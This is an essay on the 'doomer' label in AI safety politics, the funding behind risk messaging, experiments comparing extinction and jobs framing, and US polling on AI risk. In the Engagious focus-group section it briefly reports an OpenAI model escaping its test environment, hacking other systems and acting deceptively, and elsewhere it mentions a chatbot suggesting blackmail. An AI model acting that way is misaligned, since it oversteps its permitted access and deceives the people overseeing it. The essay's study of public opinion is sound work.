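The meaning of "doomer" in AI was unsettled at first. In April 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether he counted as a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt replied in Techdirt that a doomer invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, has absorbed too much science fiction, wants AI stopped, and expects frightened people to fund his efforts. By Weiss-Blatt's criteria, Marcus did not qualify, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris did. The definition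 took doomers' lack of evidence for granted when a critic ought to prove it, but it was at least narrow.

The word has since spread to people who agree on very little. Some may think only that an AI catastrophe is worth guarding against, as a homeowner insures against a fire that probably won't happen. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey, who put the odds at 5%, could easily hold that view. Others may think catastrophe is quite likely and still want to build the technology. Elon Musk puts his p(doom) at about 20% and runs an AI company.

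The belief that development must stop is also separate, and it does not require high odds of doom. James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, considered a 1% chance enough. Turner gives odds of one in three but asked companies to slow their largest training runs rather than halt AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If supporting a slowdown makes someone a doomer, the label fits most of those researchers.

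Apart from its rudeness, the main argument against the word "doomer" is that it lumps people with different views into one movement. A LessWrong reader of Landau-Taylor's essay objected that writing about a single doomer movement was condescending to people who were worried. Lumping them together also blurs the line between moderates and radicals, which Simpson and colleagues thought could hurt the moderates.

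People who use the word reply that they have to call the movement something. It spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and its members have never settled on a name. "AI safety" also covers researchers with different concerns. Yudkowsky's circle tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few others adopted. Some of those called doomers have accepted the insult, as David Krueger did in the title of his memoir, and Koçak and colleagues pair "doomers" with AI "boomers" in an academic paper. The reply is a fair answer to the complaint that the word is rude. But any single name will mislead if the people it covers have different beliefs and demands, and "people who want a pause" is only slightly longer.

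### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Sacks has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" and implies that people are stirring up alarm for financial gain.

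Some of it is paid for. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for established video creators, who had to devote 60% of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

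A few rich donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, fund many of the safety groups. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. He and another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump therefore accuse the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic has answered that it wants more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the industry, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but he saw "a real risk" that many of them were too cozy with AI companies to propose anything that would hurt the companies.

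Parts of the accusation are accurate, and viewers deserve to know who paid for a video. The claim that these donors created the public's dislike of AI is much less plausible. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. If donor-funded warnings about extinction had created the dislike, existential risk would probably have ranked higher.

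The funded creators did not always talk about doom, either. Janet Oganah, a creator in the Berkeley fellowship, posts mainly about AI and work. Hank Green, who hosted the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The frightening version does spread furthest, though. Few people watched YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might resort to blackmail. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, the video reached 10 million views.

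Opponents of AI rules face the same suspicion. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Their posts were similar enough to hint at a coordinated campaign, according to Johnston (2026) in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. The bill's supporters were worried about Chinese power, not human extinction.

### A study of 10,000 tweets

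Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), written for the newsletter Model Republic, is the most detailed attempt so far to find out who attacks AI safety advocates. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting hostile claims about the movement. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (an organisation that tests what AI models can do), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

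The nine lines were all in use before September 2026, and all spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation on September 8, which drew 173 million views. Johnston also connects the rise to Amodei's essay on pacing, which probably explains the sudden interest in METR. He found heavy posting around the time Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". It came from the White House, the All-In podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the industry's political groups, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But some of the busiest accounts had no known connection to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few commentators on the left who dismiss the warnings as corporate hype.

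Johnston, who favours regulation, asked whether the backlash was a coordinated campaign. He concludes that much of it was, and that the accusation of paid influence "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He is open about the money on his own side and about the critics who have no industry ties. However, he searched for hostile posts and then studied the accounts that wrote them, so the study can show which of those accounts were loudest but not how common their opinions are among Twitter users, let alone voters. A random sample of all tweets about AI might show that the attacks were a small part of the conversation, or that thousands of ordinary people were making them too.

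The spike is also weak evidence of coordination. When a post gets 173 million views, people who disagree with it will respond in the same week even if nobody organises them. Shared wording, payments or instructions would be better evidence.

### Is the label about extinction?

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt would not call Marcus a doomer for worrying about misinformation. At that time, people used the word mainly in response to one message. By 2026 the super PACs were using it for the whole AI safety community, and other critics had linked it to different suspicions. The New American, a conservative magazine, asked in a headline whether the "AI Doomer Wave" was real alarm or "a Scheme for Control" (Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*).

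Of the attacks that Johnston collected, only "doomer cult" clearly depends on a prediction of doom. Several of the others would work just as well against somebody who had never mentioned extinction. The argument that liability law is sufficient can be used against any new rule, and "woke" probably suits campaigners against biased algorithms better than it suits PauseAI.

Yet it took an extinction warning, and a very widely seen one, to provoke the accounts. The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, would make a useful comparison because it asked for a way to slow AI without mentioning extinction. If the same accounts attacked those employees as fiercely, in proportion to the attention the letter got, calls for limits are enough to provoke them. If they mostly left the letter alone, the extinction message probably mattered. Applying Johnston's method to tweets from a longer period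 could answer this.

If AI safety advocates stopped talking about extinction, opponents would still insult them, since "Luddite" was already in use in 2015. But "doomer" is a more effective insult when prominent researchers are predicting doom, and a p(doom) figure makes the prediction short enough to mock.

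## Experiments that compare messages about AI risk

An extinction warning could persuade at least as many people as a warning about jobs, even though it is easier to mock. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different messages and comparing their answers afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the messages.

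Several teams have tested messages about AI this way, and others have used focus groups or surveyed an audience before and after a talk. Most wanted to know whether a message raises concern about AI or support for rules, and few looked for anything like a backlash.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article described only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

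Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

Johanna also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be chance. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause.

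The best tone may therefore depend on what a campaigner is asking for. An article about promising safety work can convince people that regulation would help, but it can also convince them that AI development doesn't need to stop. Readers supported regulation more if they thought it would be effective and found the article credible, and readers overall found the fearful article less credible than the others. This fits the theory that frightening messages need a believable remedy. But Johanna controlled only which article people read, and those who already wanted AI regulated may have been more willing to believe it.

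Each tone had only one article, so something else about the texts could explain the differences. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the statistical analysis was messy.

The fearful article raised support for AI rules relative to the control group, which is still useful evidence against the idea that frightening talk of catastrophe turns people against them. This is an average, so a minority may have reacted badly, but they were outnumbered.

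### Newcomers and experts

Warnings seem to change people's views most when the subject is new to them. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He then answered counterarguments for about 35 minutes and took questions. Organisers surveyed the audience before and after.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and the rest not changing it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered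 it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not after it, and they would include anyone who left because the talk annoyed them. The event is good evidence that a long, two-sided conversation can persuade interested newcomers, but we can't infer much from it about people who would never attend one.

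In a small pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who are asked whether an article changed their minds may guess which answer the researcher wants and give it.

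Professionals changed their views much less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, of whom 87 passed the reading test. Each read one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

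Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and no text was clearly more effective than the others. Only about 22 people read each text, so the study could have missed anything but a large difference. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some were scornful when Field asked what was wrong with the text they had read. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared the argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from the growth of computing power.

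Before reading anything, 77% of these people agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea, central to the argument for extinction risk, that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with that argument. Scepticism may also lead to unfamiliarity, because people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

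### How a ranking of 18 messages works

The main experimental evidence against extinction framing is a ranking of messages about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

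Each person saw 15 screens, each showing four messages chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. With this method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, people don't have to rank a long list and can't give every message a high mark.

The survey produced 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 screens. With four messages on each, that makes 63,780 appearances, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is:

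score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

A message scores +1 if everyone picks it as best whenever it appears, and −1 if everyone picks it as worst. Suppose, with invented counts, that a jobs message and an extinction message each appear 3,540 times. If people pick the jobs message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it scores (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.20. If they pick the extinction message as best 600 times and as worst 1,100 times, it scores about −0.14.

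In the actual results, messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The weapons messages are a form of security framing, so extinction framing did worse than both security framing and messages about jobs and children. The researchers suspected, though, that worries about global security at the time had helped the weapons messages, which did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

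On every screen, people pick one best message and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 would make people more willing to act. The method can't detect a backlash, because a low score means only that people preferred the other messages on the list.

Random error matters less than the choice of messages. With 3,540 appearances, chance would typically move a score by no more than about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because the same people judged each message several times. But each theme had only three messages, so one that did badly could pull down the average, as happened with mental health. Without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," that theme would have averaged zero. Three different extinction messages might have scored higher or lower.

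### Why the fear study and the ranking seem to disagree

In Johanna's experiment, a frightening article about catastrophe raised support for regulation and a pause. In the ranking study, messages about existential risk came last. These results can both be right because the studies compared different things.

Johanna compared articles about catastrophe with no article, but did not test one about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs and children, but had no group that read nothing. An extinction warning could easily be better than no warning and worse than a warning about jobs.

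The table gives two invented cases. Each number is the share of people willing to act after reading one message, minus the share among people who read nothing.

| Message | Every message helps | The extinction message backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 points | +12 points |
| Weapons of mass destruction | +9 points | +4 points |
| Extinction | +6 points | −5 points |

A MaxDiff survey would probably rank the messages in the same order whether every message increases support or the extinction message reduces it. But campaigners who can talk only about extinction should speak up only in the first case. Johanna's results suggest that the first case is closer to the truth, at least for support for regulation.

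Length may also matter. An article has room to explain how a catastrophe could happen and what might prevent it, while a one-line message relies on what readers already believe. The outcomes differed too. Johanna mostly asked what people thought of a risk or a policy, whereas the ranking was about what would get them to act. Approving of a new agency takes no effort, and people may need a more personal reason to write to a politician.

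The ranking is the more relevant of the two studies for a campaigner who can choose any topic, but the most popular topic may not lead to the policy the campaigner wants. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits and pre-release safety tests, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that such a campaign could instead produce only age limits for chatbots.

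### Promises and signatures

The ranking also relied on people's guesses about what would make them act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave people a real petition to sign and found that such guesses can be badly wrong.

In late 2024, researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read no statement, and the others read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two.

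In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A single short text about jobs can therefore shift opinion modestly. The experiment did not include a statement about extinction, so it cannot show whether one would have shifted opinion more or less than the statements about jobs.

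Participants could also choose one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. About 43% said they would sign one, but when they got a link to the petition on Change.org at the end of the survey, only around 3% of the sample signed. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement reduced stated willingness to sign by about 3 points, even though the balanced statement had raised demand for intervention by politicians.

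In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the top theme in the ranking, may therefore be the topic that people most readily say would move them, yet lead few of them to write to Congress.

### Executives' warnings and a real escape

Extinction warnings are about an event that has never happened. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious had the chance to see whether a real incident would make the danger easier to believe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

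Both scripts started with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and proposals for regulation. In late July, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Over the following weeks, more details emerged about an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious told its August groups about the incident instead of showing them the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering, and conservatives grudgingly accepted some regulation.

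Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, whereas the credibility of an actual break-in doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Or any audience may find an event more convincing than a prediction, whoever makes it. The two rounds can't separate these explanations, because Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time.

The August script made other changes too. It admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. It also argued that AI is "dehumanizing" instead of arguing that it makes people dumber, which had failed because AI users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and focus groups are usually too small to represent anyone else. A better test would recruit several hundred conservatives at the same time and randomly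 assign each to hear about either the executives or the escape.

Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If the wider public responds the same way, a campaign for such measures may not need to convince people that AI could kill them.

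### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some of the earliest hostility to extinction warnings came from people who wanted AI regulated and thought the warnings hindered this. The June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País that the idea "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Some of the industry's critics shared this objection with at least one of its executives, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who also thought that present problems deserved full attention.

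In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing today. Such talk supposedly does this by attracting hype and investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helping companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

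A simpler version of the argument is about individuals. People can only worry about so much, so someone who has just read about extinction might care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. For some time hardly anyone tested this claim, although critics on the side making it had insisted in Scientific American that AI policy be "science-driven".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control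 group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be the same for all three subjects.

Participants then judged whether AI could cause various problems, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the effects would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A dash means there is no result for that question.

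| Question about present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would the effects be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. The strongest sign of distraction in the three experiments came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter 0.42 points less out of ten. This result did not recur in June with a larger American sample. Allowing for random error, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

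Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the fall in May narrowly missed significance, and the only effect on concern about present harms that remained clearly significant was the rise in February. This gives some support to the argument in the LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* that fear of one danger from AI tends to strengthen fear of others, but the rise in June was too weak to confirm it.

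People in all groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" reduce concern about present ones.

"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because participants never had to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten. But a regulator with 50 inspectors has to decide how many will look for biased hiring software and how many will test frontier models. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from other risks, but they don't show how the warnings affect political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure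 than months of news coverage.

The evidence on institutions is weaker, since nobody can randomly assign governments to hear about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that institutions were distracted from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

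One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The authors concede that Britain's AI safety summit that month concentrated on existential risk, and that priorities can conflict in places. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. None of this shows what governments and donors would have done without the warnings. Present harms might have received even more attention.

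Extinction warnings probably don't make readers care noticeably less about present harms, and nobody has shown that they divert much public money or effort. But critics such as Sarah Myers West opposed the pause letter because they believed such warnings distract from those harms, and the experiments came too late to win them over.

### Party cues, replies and hostility

A message about AI risk could persuade most readers and still provoke a backlash, by giving a minority a reason to organise against it or by making the cause seem to belong to one political party.

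Battiston and colleagues' experiment provides the most relevant evidence on division. The pessimistic statement had more influence on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative, so reading either tended to bring the two sides closer together. The statements also reduced support for the purely optimistic and purely pessimistic petitions. The results were similar in all three countries, and the researchers think this may help explain why parties looking for a divisive issue had not taken up AI.

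That is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about jobs without starting a partisan fight, but the politician in the experiment was fictitious and the statements did not name a party. In real life, voters usually know a politician's party, and many base their opinions on it. A message that had not been divisive could become partisan when a well-known Democrat or Republican repeats it.

A newer randomised trial, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, varies how participants see themselves, not who is speaking. Between August and November 2026, the researchers planned to ask participants to reflect on different identities, such as their economic one, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial has no published results yet, but its outcome measure would suit the distraction debate well because participants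 have to choose between causes, unlike those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Researchers have studied opponents' replies even less. When Engagious tested an optimistic script against its own case for safety rules, the focus groups doubted the promised leaps in health, food production and the economy. They also did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. An industry group might have chosen stronger arguments. Many real opponents spend less time promising benefits than attacking the people who give the warnings, calling them members of a "doomer cult" or tools of billionaires. Some conservative men in the groups raised another common reply themselves, that nothing will restrain China if the United States restrains its companies. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

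None of these experiments measured whether a message makes people angry at the speaker or makes them want to join the other side. The closest evidence is a handful of scornful comments from Field's experts, with no comparison group. Even Trippenbach and colleagues, who advocate concrete-harm framing, warn that companies could respond to a campaign about present harms by calling it a moral panic or regulatory overreach.

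Researchers could test directly whether the message causes the backlash by giving each person one warning, about extinction, jobs or hacking, with the same speaker and the same demand each time. Half of each group would then read an industry reply that calls the speaker a doomer. A month later, all participants would say whether they trust the speaker and support the demand, and the researchers would compare Democrats' answers with Republicans'.

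Such a study would be expensive because it would need about 3,100 people in each of its six groups to reliably detect a five-point difference between two messages in how much the reply damages them. The total, nearly 19,000 people, is far more than any of these teams recruited. But if the reply reduced trust in the speaker more after an extinction warning than after a warning about jobs, that would be direct evidence that the choice of message makes a backlash worse.

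## What polls show about fear, support for rules and party

Polls cover the years in which the warnings spread, so they provide a longer but cruder test than the message experiments. If publicity turned the public against AI safety, worry about AI or support for rules should have fallen since 2023.

### Where opinion stood in 2023

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question had included the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have primed people to worry. YouGov therefore asked another 1,000 people and moved the question about the pause later. It also listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly be one. Again, 46% were concerned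 about AI, which ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

Wording still affected the answers. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked the same 1,000 people about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were. Anyone concerned about the specific danger should also be concerned about the general one, so naming a danger seems to create some of the concern that pollsters record.

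In the larger poll, 69% supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. In the smaller poll, YouGov randomly varied the introduction. Support was 57% among people who read no arguments, 61% among those who read about the leaders' fears, and 60% among those who also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. Adding the critics' case hardly reduced support, at least in a short survey.

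The extinction statement had about as much support. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, polled US adults on June 2 and 3, days after the statement appeared, and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 other Americans through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the replies of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a reply could fit several.

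| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common complaint was partly about the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change would kill people sooner. Someone can hold either view and still want AI regulated, and several people who ruled out extinction wanted AI to be monitored or were worried about how governments would use it.

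Mockery was rare, with about ten people (2.9%) mentioning science fiction. The study does not list distrust of the signatories as a theme either, though respondents may not have known who had signed. The answers look more like disagreement about priorities than hostility to the people giving the warning, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and people do not always know why they hold an opinion.

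The third reason, that AI was not a threat yet, was the one that later events could most easily weaken. One respondent wrote in 2023, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages." Three years later, AI agents were breaking into companies' systems.

### Fear after three years of warnings

The share of people concerned that AI could end the human race had fallen from 46% to 37% by March 2025, then rose to 43% in June, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. This drop is the closest these polls come to showing a public backlash, but it is weak evidence. People may have grown tired of the warnings, or they may have got used to chatbots and heard less about extinction than in spring 2023.

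The warnings became much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults that month, 63% saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

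In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". This figure isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 46%, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race. A potential threat to survival is a much milder prospect, and more people will say they are concerned about it, so the higher figure doesn't show that fear has soared.

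Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a stricter question. Between May 29 and June 3, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 27% said yes. Within four months, three questions about roughly the same fear got 27%, 63% and 73% agreement. The September news may explain part of the difference, but the wording also does, since each question was easier to say yes to than the one before.

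Quinnipiac also asked one question both before and after the September warnings. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. So pessimism about AI's effect on daily life grew before the loudest extinction warnings, which did not noticeably increase or reverse it.

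Distrust of AI executives did not stop people from taking the danger seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 26% of Politico's respondents thought those leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. If both figures hold for the whole public, at least 48% of Americans distrust the executives without calling their warnings a stunt, although some of them may have no opinion about the warnings.

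However, when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A campaigner could reasonably take this as support for framing AI risk as a security issue, but it does not show that warnings about autonomous AI put people off.

These polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of chatbots or worries about jobs, because there is no comparable public that never heard the warnings. Britain can't serve as a comparison, since its people had many of the same experiences. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry there too, after a week of warnings. The polls do make it hard to argue that publicity caused a collapse in concern, but they can't rule out that a different message would have raised concern further.

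### Slow down, pause or stop?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28, 64% thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

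It is harder to say how many want a pause, because pollsters have offered people different choices.

| Survey | What people could support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, with no arguments given | 57% for, 22% against |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
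| Politico, September 2026 | An outright pause, because AI is now advanced enough | 48% for |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is based on a survey of 1,509 adults. Support for a pause appears to rise and then fall from the top of the table to the bottom, but the changes could come entirely from the wording, because no two of these pollsters asked the same question. Politico, for example, also let respondents say that companies should keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. In the same month, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until a new regulator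 sets rules and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with the proposal.

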